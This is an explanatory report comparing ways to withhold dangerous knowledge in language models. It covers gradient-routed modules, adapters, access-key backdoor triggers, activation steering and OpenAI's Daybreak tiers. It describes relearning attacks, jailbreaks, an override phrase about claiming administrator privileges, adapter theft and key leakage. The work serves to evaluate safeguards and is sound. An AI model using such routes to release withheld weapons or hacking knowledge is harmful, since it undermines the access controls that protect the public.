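To test how well the removed knowledge could be recovered, the researchers trained each model further on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, making up to 200 passes over the same text, and kept the best result. The scores are compute ratios averaged over five profiles, one with every domain off and four with only one domain on.

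| Method | General text | Domains on | Domains off | Domains off, after recovery attempt | Training cost | Models to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5× | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1× | 1 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1× | 1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1× | 5 |

MaxEnt appears to remove the most knowledge, but nearly all of it comes back when someone trains the model further, as often happens with unlearning. Roland and colleagues report that full finetuning performed about as well as GRAM and LoRA, but the provider has to serve five complete models.

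GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, though somewhat more of the knowledge came back. GRAM did much better than filtering on the domains that were switched on, but the comparison is probably unfair. GRAM saw the domain text three or four times as often as its natural share, and it learned from all four domains, which may help each other. LoRA did at least as well as GRAM in every column except general text, where the difference is tiny. This is not very surprising, because LoRA's base model never sees the sensitive papers. The researchers also note that 40 million tokens per domain is a small amount, which suits adapters.

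The averages in the "domains off" column also combine very different scores. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Lisp, the only one of the four domains that poses no danger, lowers the average a great deal. The published figures don't include a score for virology when it is off, but if each domain scores about the same in every profile, the overall average of 0.54 implies roughly 0.69.

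A GRAM model without its virology module therefore predicts virology papers about as well as the baseline did two thirds of the way through training. Much of this remaining ability may come from knowing ordinary scientific English, which no one wants to remove, and the rest may come from biology in the general web pages and papers. Loss measures the combined effect of both. Nobody tested these models on a benchmark like WMDP-Bio or on a laboratory problem, so the results don't show whether the remaining knowledge would be useful to an attacker.

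In a sentence about how the herpes virus lies dormant, switching off the virology module made the model worse at specialised words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly affected the grammar around them. The researchers chose the sentence as an illustration, but it suggests that at least some of the loss is specific to the subject matter.

With the virology module on, the model scored 0.98 or 0.99 on virology papers, so a vetted virologist would lose almost nothing compared with a model trained on everything. People without access, including doctors and biology students outside the vetting scheme, would lose a lot, because the "virology" label covered ordinary papers from a public library of biomedical research as well as dangerous ones.

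### Sixteen profiles from one run

Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, which gives 16 capability profiles. A laboratory working on both vaccines and medical isotopes could have virology and nuclear physics without cybersecurity. But GRAM never runs more than one module at a time during training, so it was not obvious that several would work together.

The researchers tested this by switching on all four at once, with both GRAM and LoRA:

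| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

GRAM's modules combine much better than the adapters do. With all four adapters on, a LoRA model is hardly better at cybersecurity than with the cybersecurity adapter off, and it gets considerably worse at general text. GRAM also gets a little worse at general text, although the error margins overlap. The difference seems to come from the training procedure. When the researchers gave GRAM adapters instead of modules, or trained ordinary modules by the LoRA procedure, the results depended on the procedure, not on whether the model used adapters or modules. They don't yet know why GRAM's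 modules combine better.

Published results cover six of the sixteen profiles: all modules off, each module on alone, and all modules on. No one has published scores for the ten profiles with two or three modules on, but they would probably fall in between.

In the main comparison, GRAM needs a fifth of the training compute that filtering does because the comparison covers five profiles. Filtering needs a separate training run for each profile, while GRAM needs one run for all of them. With all sixteen profiles, the saving would be sixteenfold. A company that wanted only a public model and a professional one would save a single run. LoRA also needs only one training run, so GRAM has no clear compute advantage over it for a customer who needs one domain at a time.

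GRAM also makes the model larger. Four modules add 40% to the feed-forward weights the provider has to store, and each module that is on adds 10% to the feed-forward weights in use. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers shortened GRAM's training so that it used the same total computation as the baseline.

A provider could also set a switch to a value between 0 and 1. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post from 2025, suggested partly switching off dangerous parts of a network, and Roland and colleagues found that this works with GRAM. As they raised a module's setting from 0 to 1, performance in its domain improved steadily and general performance stayed flat. In principle, a medical student could use a model with the virology module set to 0.5. But it isn't clear which facts would come back first, and a provider would need to know that before offering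 partial access.

### When half the labels are missing

All of these experiments depend on the developer knowing which documents are about virology. Nobody knows this for web text, because the classifiers that sort training data miss some documents and wrongly flag others, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their word list.

Roland and colleagues therefore hid the labels of half the training data from a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, so half of the virology papers were used to train the core. With GRAM, the researchers ran and updated the core and every module on unlabelled text. With all four domains off, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. After a recovery attempt, GRAM's score rose to 0.76, still below the other two.

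This is the best evidence that GRAM can do something filtering can't, and it agrees with the earlier Wikipedia experiment. Absorption could again explain it. The labelled half of the virology papers is enough to make the virology module specialise, and the module then picks up much of the unlabelled half. Shilov and colleagues saw this more directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with the Spanish confined to dedicated weights. When they gave it unlabelled Spanish text, most of the learning still happened in the dedicated weights.

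It's less clear how much this would help with real data, because the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a classifier's mistakes are systematic. The classifier might miss every document in an unfamiliar format, or every discussion that avoids the usual technical terms, and the module might then never learn to recognise such text. The researchers list this as future work.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the model would serve vetted users. To get good results, the team had to shrink each module from 10% of the baseline's feed-forward width to 1.25%. They then reported scores only with every module off, so a virologist can't tell from them how much virology such a small module holds when it is on.

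### Larger models and a small attack

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger models. Virology was always on, and the other three domains were off.

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size. On the domains that were switched off, its score fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, while filtering's fell from 0.67 to 0.42. After an attempt to recover the removed knowledge, GRAM scored 1.09 at the smallest size and 0.45 at the largest. Anthropic concludes that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the models grew.

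The researchers acknowledge that part of that trend comes from how they set up the attack. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per domain. For the smallest model, this was more than a fifth of all the text on that domain in the training data, which is why the attack could push it past the baseline. For the largest model, it was about 0.2%. A fixed amount of text achieves less against a model that has missed more.

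Half a million tokens is also very little for a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 300 million tokens, about 600 times as many. Shilov and colleagues measured how much training it took to fully restore a model's biology knowledge, but no one has published that figure for GRAM.

Roland and colleagues note in a blog post that larger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the domains they are supposed to have lost. Their scores can fall anyway because a compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. The post also describes the widening gap as a gap in virology, but virology was switched on in this experiment. The scores are averages for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, so they don't show a trend for virology or how much of the widening is due to Lisp.

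The two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, had one training run each, while the smaller ones had three. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored 1.51 on virology, far above every other result. The researchers trace this to a change in their software. In the smaller runs, updates meant for the core had leaked into the modules and weakened them, and the team compensated by showing the model more domain text. They fixed the leak for the largest run but kept the extra text, so the largest GRAM model wasn't trained in the same way as the rest. This doesn't undermine the removal scores much, because fixing the leak in a 200-million-parameter model barely changed them.

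### From an experiment to a product

The GRAM models can only continue a text. A commercial model goes through much more training to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests, and no one has tested how this training affects the modules. If a developer did it with the virology module on, some of the knowledge might move into the core, but if the module were off, the model might never learn to use it well. Roland and colleagues say that further training could either reinforce the separation or erode it. In a mildly encouraging result from filtering, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtered models responded better to refusal training than an unfiltered one did.

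A developer would also have to choose the domains before an expensive training run. If cybersecurity then proved too entangled with ordinary programming, the developer could not easily redraw the boundary. The researchers expect putting GRAM into production to take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

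GRAM's supporters have nevertheless promoted it for open-weight models. Anthropic's position on such models, published in July 2026, cites the research. AE Studio's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, presents GRAM as a way to remove dangerous knowledge before release. It also summarises a Wall Street Journal article by Judd Rosenblatt, who works at the company and is one of the researchers. He wants the United States to use GRAM to build the most capable open-weight model. According to the newsletter, the protection "held even when attackers tried to train it back in".

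That claim is too strong for an attack with half a million tokens. As with a filtered model, people who download the weights can train them for longer or paste the missing papers into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect pasted material to work against their own method too. A developer who only wants to publish a restricted model could filter the data instead. GRAM is worth the trouble if the developer also wants to keep a complete version for vetted customers, or can't label the data reliably.

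### Could a model work out what is missing?

When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues shared their work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after release and rederive any knowledge they lack. Someone replied that the same question applies to filtering, and argued that both would still help. In their example, someone gives an advanced model a huge amount of virology to read, and the model derives instructions for a weapon from it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor what it reads and step in before it answers. Supplying millions of tokens of virology is also harder for an attacker than asking a model that already knows the subject.

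This answer is fair for hosted models but not for published weights, and it brings back the classifiers that GRAM was supposed to make less important. The reply is also not meant to address the harder possibility that a model could reason its way to the missing virology from general biology. Filtering has the same problem. Larger GRAM models are better at the removed domains in absolute terms, which is some reason to worry. The existing models can't settle the matter, because the largest has 5 billion parameters and none was trained in reasoning.

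## Adapters and access keys that restore knowledge for authorised requests

GRAM's modules have to be in place before pretraining starts. A provider can instead add the restricted knowledge to a model trained without it, or leave the knowledge in the model and make the model withhold it unless a request includes proof of permission. Researchers have built systems of both kinds, mostly for company documents. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and someone in the finance office both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The model can draw on patient records to answer the cardiologist, but only on payroll and supply costs to answer the finance office.

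Patient records are easier to control than virology. They are private, so a model bought from outside has probably never been trained on them, and the hospital already keeps a list of who may open each file. Virology papers are mostly public, most models have been trained on a lot of them, and nobody has sorted them by who may know what. The software that checks permissions should carry over to dangerous knowledge fairly easily, but it's less clear that the test results will.

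### A small product of matrices

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, leaves W alone and adds a second term:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, called the rank, is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to d numbers. Training changes only A and B.

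Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, a common size, so it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, A and B have 262,144 weights each, so the adapter has 524,288 in total, or 3.1% as many as W. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d by k matrix has r(d + k) weights, compared with dk in the matrix itself.

Rank-64 adapters on all the large matrices in the layers of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, have about 160 million weights, or 2.4% of the model. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 320 megabytes, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the model. Fleshman and colleagues say their adapters were under 0.1% of the model, which looks too low for the ranks they used.

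The low rank also limits what an adapter can learn, because at rank 64 it can change a layer's output in only 64 of 4,096 independent directions. The adapters in the AdapterSwap experiments were trained on an average of about 50 million tokens each. That is slightly more than in the GRAM comparison, but far less text than in the papers O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. An adapter for all of virology would need to hold more than any adapter tested for this purpose.

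### Choosing adapters by permission

AdapterSwap groups documents by their access rules and trains one adapter on each group. When a user asks a question, a small separate model compares it with samples from each group and ranks the adapters by relevance. The software then loads the highest-ranked adapter that the user is authorised to use.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a restricted group. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. In a separate test, they deleted documents from a group, retrained its adapter without them, and measured perplexity on the deleted documents.

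| Base model | User has access | User has no access | Right adapter, retrained without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

The access control works, since users without permission lose the benefit of the adapter. But the last column suggests that the benefit is mostly memory of particular documents. A Llama-2 adapter trained on the rest of a website, but not the page being tested, did only a little better than one trained on a different site. That may be fine for a company that wants its assistant to recall its own files. But a vetted virologist will mostly ask questions that no document in the training data answers word for word, and these experiments provide little evidence of how much an adapter would help her.

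The software also picked the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time. Since it removes forbidden adapters before loading anything, a wrong choice gives the user a worse answer but doesn't expose restricted data.

*AC-LoRA* (2025) takes a similar approach. It stores each adapter with numerical summaries of the documents used to train it. When a question arrives, the system finds the permitted adapters whose documents match it most closely and combines their outputs, giving closer matches more weight, with no further training. The paper reports answers as good as or better than those of leading methods for mixing adapters, while keeping the restricted datasets separate.

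### An audit that includes weapons questions

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing dangerous knowledge in *Permissioned LLMs*. One of their five test sets is WMDP, the weapons-related questions whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues used. Jayaraman's team treated WMDP's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions as three restricted domains, and trained one rank-64 adapter per domain on each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

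They also give a short proof that their access control is correct. Data from each domain changes only that domain's adapter. A surrounding system checks who the user is and loads only the adapters on that user's approved list, which the user can't edit, so no answer can depend on a forbidden adapter. They explicitly exclude the base model's own weights from the proof, although those weights contribute to every answer.

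That exclusion hardly matters for a company's sales figures, but it matters a great deal for weapons knowledge. Jayaraman and colleagues note that the WMDP questions appeared after both base models' training data ended, but the underlying biology is much older, and they did not filter it out of the base models. The proof holds even though a user without the biology adapter still gets whatever biology Llama learned in pretraining.

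To check that the system works in practice, the researchers propose an audit. An auditor asks the same question as two users with different permissions and compares the results by two measures:

- The utility gap is the difference in answer quality between the right adapter and a wrong one.
- The distinguishability score measures how reliably the auditor can tell from the model's predictions which domain is switched on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

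On WMDP, distinguishability was between 0.98 and 1.00. Jayaraman and colleagues consider this the better measure because it stays high even when the utility gap is small. For dangerous knowledge, the utility gap seems more important. In one test, they split a large collection of medical questions into ten artificial domains. The auditor could usually tell which adapter was on, with scores from 0.77 to 1.00, but the utility gap was close to zero, so a user with the wrong adapter got answers that were just as good. This is an extreme case, since an algorithm had drawn the boundaries within a single dataset, but a virology adapter could pass such an audit even if an attacker could get almost all the same knowledge without it.

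The larger utility gaps also seem to reflect memorisation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the gap in exact answers reached about 50 percentage points with one domain on. The Llama adapters got only 2% of new SimpleQA questions exactly right, so the gap must come from questions they had trained on. The single-domain adapters did better on new WMDP questions, answering 49% correctly on Llama and 58% on Mistral, where guessing would give about 25%. The published comparison has no score for the base models without an adapter, so it isn't clear how much of this accuracy came from the adapters.

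### A password in the prompt

Jayaraman and colleagues also tried to save resources by training a single adapter on all the domains and putting a label such as "use domain 1" in front of each question. The label had little effect on the model's answers, and the auditor's score fell to about 0.5. But they had trained the model only on correct answers with the right label, and had not trained it to refuse when the label was wrong.

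*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to make restricted knowledge available when a request includes an access key. The key is a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The paper describes the key as a backdoor trigger, a technique that attackers normally use to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

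The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same question. For a restricted question x with the key λ, the preferred answer y₁ is a detailed one and the rejected answer y₂ is a refusal. The loss is

L = −log σ( β log [f(y₁ | λ, x) / f₀(y₁ | λ, x)] − β log [f(y₂ | λ, x) / f₀(y₂ | λ, x)] )

Here f is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and f₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the detailed answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal. Without the key, the two answers swap places, so the same question trains the model to refuse. Liu and colleagues add a similar term for ordinary questions, which the model should answer with or without the key.

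The researchers tested the method on three Llama models in two settings. In the first, they restricted all medical knowledge, using about 7,300 questions that patients had asked doctors online. With the key, the Llama 3 version scored 92.5 on medical questions, against 91.8 for a model with ordinary medical training and no lock. General knowledge hardly changed. In the second setting, they restricted facts about fictional authors, which they had first taught the model.

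The headline results are very good, with 99.67% precision and 100% recall for Llama 3 on medicine. Precision here is the share of the model's answers that went to requests it was supposed to answer, so it is a poor guide to leakage when most of the test requests are legitimate. The fictional-author test had 4,000 requests that the model should answer and 400 that it should not. Llama 3's precision of 98.88% on that test implies that it answered about 43 of the 400, or 11%. The smaller Llama 2 model answered about 17% of them and the larger one about 1%. On medicine, the same calculation gives less than 1% for all three models. A leak rate of 11% is harmless for facts about fictional authors but would be hard to accept for pathogens.

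Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys of various lengths and report that the models refused every time. Guessing a key is unrealistic anyway, because Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and a ten-token key therefore has about 10⁴⁵ possible values. The model still has the knowledge and has learned to refuse requests without the key, so the obvious attacks are those that work on refusal training in general, such as jailbreaks. The robustness test tried only wrong keys and did not cover these attacks.

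*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, by Khan, uses separate keys for separate roles and scrambles the model's internal state just before it produces a word if the key is wrong. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, replaces the visible key with a subtle signal that the system adds to each query according to the user's rights. The model learns to give sensitive information only when it detects the right signal.

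### Changing the activations by permission

*Permit* leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters its activations while it writes an answer. The researchers gave two open models the same question and document with different statements of the user's access level, and recorded how the activations shifted. The shifts were concentrated in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

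The method therefore adjusts only a small number of directions. If h is the activation in some layer and the rows of a matrix R are the chosen directions, then z = Rh is a short list saying how far h extends along each of them. For each permission p, the researchers trained a small matrix W_p and a list of offsets b_p, which produce the corrected values z′ = W_p z + b_p. The model then continues with

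h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z)

where α sets the strength. The best setting was about 0.5. Weaker corrections let restricted facts through, and stronger ones also suppressed facts the user was allowed to see.

The test used hospital documents, four staff roles and four permission levels per role. The model had the full document in its prompt each time and was supposed to reveal only the permitted parts. Leakage is the share of answers that disclosed something restricted. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well the answers gave the permitted facts.

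| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: F1 | Llama-3.1-8B: leakage | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 85.3 | 96.8% | 77.3 | 97.0% |
| Permission rules in the instructions | 83.2 | 9.0% | 53.8 | 42.2% |
| ControlNet, an earlier activation method | 61.6 | 1.0% | 61.7 | 17.7% |
| Permit | 82.8 | 0.0% | 80.4 | 2.5% |

Permit does much better than written rules. When the researchers added instructions such as "pretend you have administrator privileges", leakage on Llama rose to 1.0%, compared with 14.0% for written rules. They offer no formal guarantee and expect that attackers who adapt to the method might do better. Permit adds less than 0.002% to the number of weights, and an answer from Llama takes 2.33 seconds instead of 2.25.

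None of this shows that Permit could keep a model from using something it learned in pretraining. The restricted facts were names, addresses and similar fields from a document in the prompt. That meant there was a definite list of things to leave out, which there isn't when a model answers a virology question.

### Where the restricted knowledge sits

If a provider trains the base model on filtered data and keeps a virology adapter on its servers, a jailbreak can't extract the adapter's knowledge. The same is true of a GRAM module that is switched off. With SudoLM, the knowledge is in the weights that everyone uses, so only the access control prevents a jailbreak from extracting it. Activation methods also depend on access control when the restricted knowledge is in the weights.

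The adapter has this advantage only if the base model really lacks the knowledge. The company systems don't test this, because their base models are ordinary open models. The LoRA baseline in the GRAM experiments does test it, and the baseline worked about as well as GRAM for one domain at a time.

There are still arguments for the lock. Besides the cost of separate model versions, Liu and colleagues object that an external filter would refuse too much, because a model with no information about who is asking may mix restricted and public knowledge in one answer. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability in the weights without damaging the model. The GRAM comparison suggests this is too pessimistic, although the filtered base model still predicted restricted text better than one would like. A lock also suits a developer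 who already has a finished model and can't afford to train a filtered one.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system with one adapter trained on private text such as company emails and another trained on the same text with personal details masked. A special token at the start of the prompt acts as a key that selects the first adapter, and any request without it gets the second. The system selected the correct adapter in all of the paper's tests. A jailbreak further down the prompt can't change the adapter, because the system checks only the first position. This keeps the private details out of the public adapter, but access to them still depends on a secret token that someone can steal.

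### Running such a system

The provider's software should use the account record to choose the adapter and ignore any instruction in the request to use a particular one. Companies are already building systems like this. IBM Developer describes an open-source project, secure-inference, which uses one adapter per domain and applies the organisation's access policy when routing each request.

To serve many adapters from one copy of the base model, the server computes Wx for a whole batch of requests together and then adds a different BAx for each user.

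A provider that controls the adapter can withdraw permission easily, because deleting one entry in the account record takes effect at the next request. With LOCKET, the provider replaces the secret token and retrains the small component that recognises it, leaving the base model and adapters unchanged. Withdrawing permission is hardest with SudoLM, because users share a single key that the model learned during training. If one user posts it online, the provider has to train the model to use a new key and send that key to everybody else. The provider also can't tell from a shared key who leaked it. A provider could avoid much of this problem by having its own software insert the key, as with Lee and colleagues' special token, so that users never see it.

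An adapter of a few hundred megabytes is much easier for a thief to copy than a large model, and it contains exactly the knowledge the provider wanted to restrict. The thief would normally also need the particular base model the adapter was designed for, but if that model is public, the adapter file is enough. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues propose a defence for models that run on people's own devices. They remove important components from the base model's weights and make the authorised adapters compensate for the loss, so that a stolen base model works badly without one. They also disguise the adapters' weights. Someone who steals a SudoLM model already has the restricted knowledge and can try to train the refusals away without finding the key.

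Jayaraman and colleagues test three ways to serve a user who has rights to several domains: averaging the adapters' outputs, merging the adapters into one, or training a new adapter on the combined data. Averaging failed badly with more than two domains. With two SimpleQA domains active, the utility gap on Llama (a larger gap is better) was 20 points with averaging, 18 with merging and 59 with a new adapter. Training a new adapter is clearly best, but covering every combination of n domains can require up to 2ⁿ − 1 adapters.

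Merging also made the system harder to audit. In one version of the WMDP test on Llama, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor recognised 93% of text from the active domain when one adapter was on, but only 53% when the system had merged two. If the software loaded the wrong combination, the provider would be less likely to notice.

Separate adapters don't stop people from combining what they learn. Two colleagues with different permissions can compare answers, and a virologist can paste an answer into a conversation she shares with an unvetted student. The student's requests would run without the adapter, but the model could still read and explain the pasted text, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with abstracts. Permit targets this kind of leak, so a provider might want to use it alongside adapters.

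## OpenAI Daybreak: a separate model for vetted security researchers

Adapters and access keys for dangerous knowledge are still mostly experimental, but OpenAI's Daybreak programme already offers approved security researchers a separately trained model that will write attack code its general models refuse to write. Daybreak also gives approved customers a general model with its outer safeguards removed. OpenAI tested both models on the same requests, so its results show how much a provider can achieve by removing those safeguards and how much requires separate training.

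### From identity checks to a separate model

Security work is dual-use at almost every step. To find out whether a software flaw is serious, a defender may have to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and the same program would help a criminal. OpenAI began by vetting users through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, as the news site TestingCatalog recounts. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer obstacles in security work, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

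On April 14 the company announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to do some new work, such as analysing compiled software without the source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the wider scheme, but at first it gave the variant only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the plan as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. US government agencies could not use the variant at launch. Eight days later, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants were going through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI also gave the variant to the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test the model's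 hacking abilities and safeguards.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7 as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test.

By then there were three levels of access, which OpenAI illustrated with two requests. The first asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An ordinary GPT-5.5 user would get either a warning that the system had flagged the chat or a refusal with an offer of a harmless version scanner. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 built a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. The second request asked the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered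 a safer way to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the tool and tested it by breaking into the practice server.

Even after OpenAI expanded Daybreak on June 22, GPT-5.5-Cyber remained available only through Trusted Access, according to the website Digital Applied (2026). On August 10 OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Lifting the filters or changing the weights

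OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the tiers at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model at the time, had system-level safeguards that screened security requests and sometimes blocked legitimate work. Daybreak Blue removed those safeguards without changing the model, and OpenAI's developer page, *Daybreak Blue*, lists the model as the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gave customers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant of Sol that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less and do better at certain security tasks.

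Customers can often tell which kind of restriction they have run into. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a system-level safeguard may block a request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model before the main model finishes its answer. In a model-level refusal, the main model replies but declines to help. Blue was designed to deal with system-level blocks.

To compare the tiers, OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests and measured how often each model responded to them. The requests include getting past a login check, gaining administrator rights on a machine, and chaining several exploits together.

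| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Lifting the filters let Sol complete only about one more request in every 200, and it still failed to complete 98% of the requests. The other refusals came from the model's own training. No account setting could remove them, so OpenAI trained another model.

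One of the published examples asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Sol gave nearly the same polite refusal with and without the filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber started explaining how to do it. A tester hired to attack a company's laptops might need such a program, but a thief can also use cookies to get into someone's accounts without a password. In May, OpenAI had said it would keep blocking credential theft and other malicious activities for approved users. The request doesn't mention authorisation or purpose, so it could have come from either a tester or a thief. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber answered anyway, preventing misuse depended on OpenAI having vetted the customer properly.

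The completion rate measures compliance, so a model that produced exploits that don't work could presumably also score 95%. OpenAI also wrote the test to show the effect of the new variant. It doesn't say how many requests the test contains, so the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% could be a handful of requests.

The test also makes Blue look less useful than it probably is. OpenAI recommends Blue for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that patches work, and the test's requests go well beyond most of that work. The React example is closer to what defenders do every day, and there Trusted Access got the user a working test instead of a warning. The August announcement gives no completion rate for this kind of work, though most Blue customers would want to know it.

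The React example also complicates the division between filters and weights. One of the two responses OpenAI shows for an ordinary user is a refusal written by the model itself, and that refusal disappears with Trusted Access. OpenAI describes the scheme as reducing refusals by classifiers. OpenAI may also have been telling the model that the user was approved, but one example isn't enough to establish this because a model can respond differently to the same request.

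### What the variant gained and lost

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on four skill tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, where an AI agent must turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs the attacker's code. It also beat Sol under Daybreak Blue at finding zero-days, which are flaws not yet reported, in current open-source software. That test also measured how well the models judged and explained the severity of the flaws they found.

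On a similar internal test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, which OpenAI says is because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. In the last test, ExploitBench, the agent starts from a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It is harder than ExploitGym because more of the program's defences are left on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. Sol under Daybreak Blue did best within the standard limit of 300 turns and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

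So the extra training made the model better at some of the tasks OpenAI trained it for, and apparently a little worse at others. Sol declined 98% of the advanced requests, yet in ExploitBench, a controlled test, it was better than the other model at building a full exploit for a browser component. Sol therefore has the skill, and its refusals evidently depend on how someone presents the task.

Daybreak's public model, Sol, has most of the restricted knowledge and has learned to withhold it, whereas in what Roland and colleagues call the gold standard, the public model never learns the restricted subject. An attacker who gets past both the filters and Sol's refusals, or who steals Sol's weights, would get most of what Red customers get. OpenAI saves a great deal of money this way, because it can train a finished model further instead of training a second one from scratch. Because the variant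 that rarely refuses has separate weights, a jailbreak or a faulty account setting on the public service can't reach it.

Even so, the variant has real costs:

- GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so customers pay for more tokens.
- It accepts much less text at once. The page for OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* gives a context window, the amount of text a model can handle in one go, of 400,000 tokens. The figure for Blue is 1,050,000. That matters to someone searching a large program for flaws.
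- OpenAI had to assess the variant's hacking abilities separately before launch, and postponed the full published safety report, or system card, to a later date.
- Variants go out of date quickly. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service on February 1, 2027, less than nine months after the preview began, and customers have to move to another model before then.

And all this buys a variant for one subject. OpenAI runs its biology programmes separately, with a different specialised model.

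The variant's results on real software are the strongest argument for the expense. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of its protective barriers. Google has fixed the high-severity one. OpenAI also reports three critical flaws in a popular database and over 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, said the model finished in less than a day what his team had tried on and off for weeks to do with earlier models. None of these results compare the variant with Sol on the same software, so some of the success may be due to the general model underneath.

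A provider might be able to get the same change in refusals without a second set of weights. OpenAI reports that its later general model, GPT-6 Astra, applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. If training can make a model stricter with teenagers, it can perhaps also make one refuse less often for approved penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems. Wybitul considered this kind of design possible but opaque. Anthropic also uses one model across its security tiers and varies the safeguards around it.

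### When the model itself goes out of bounds

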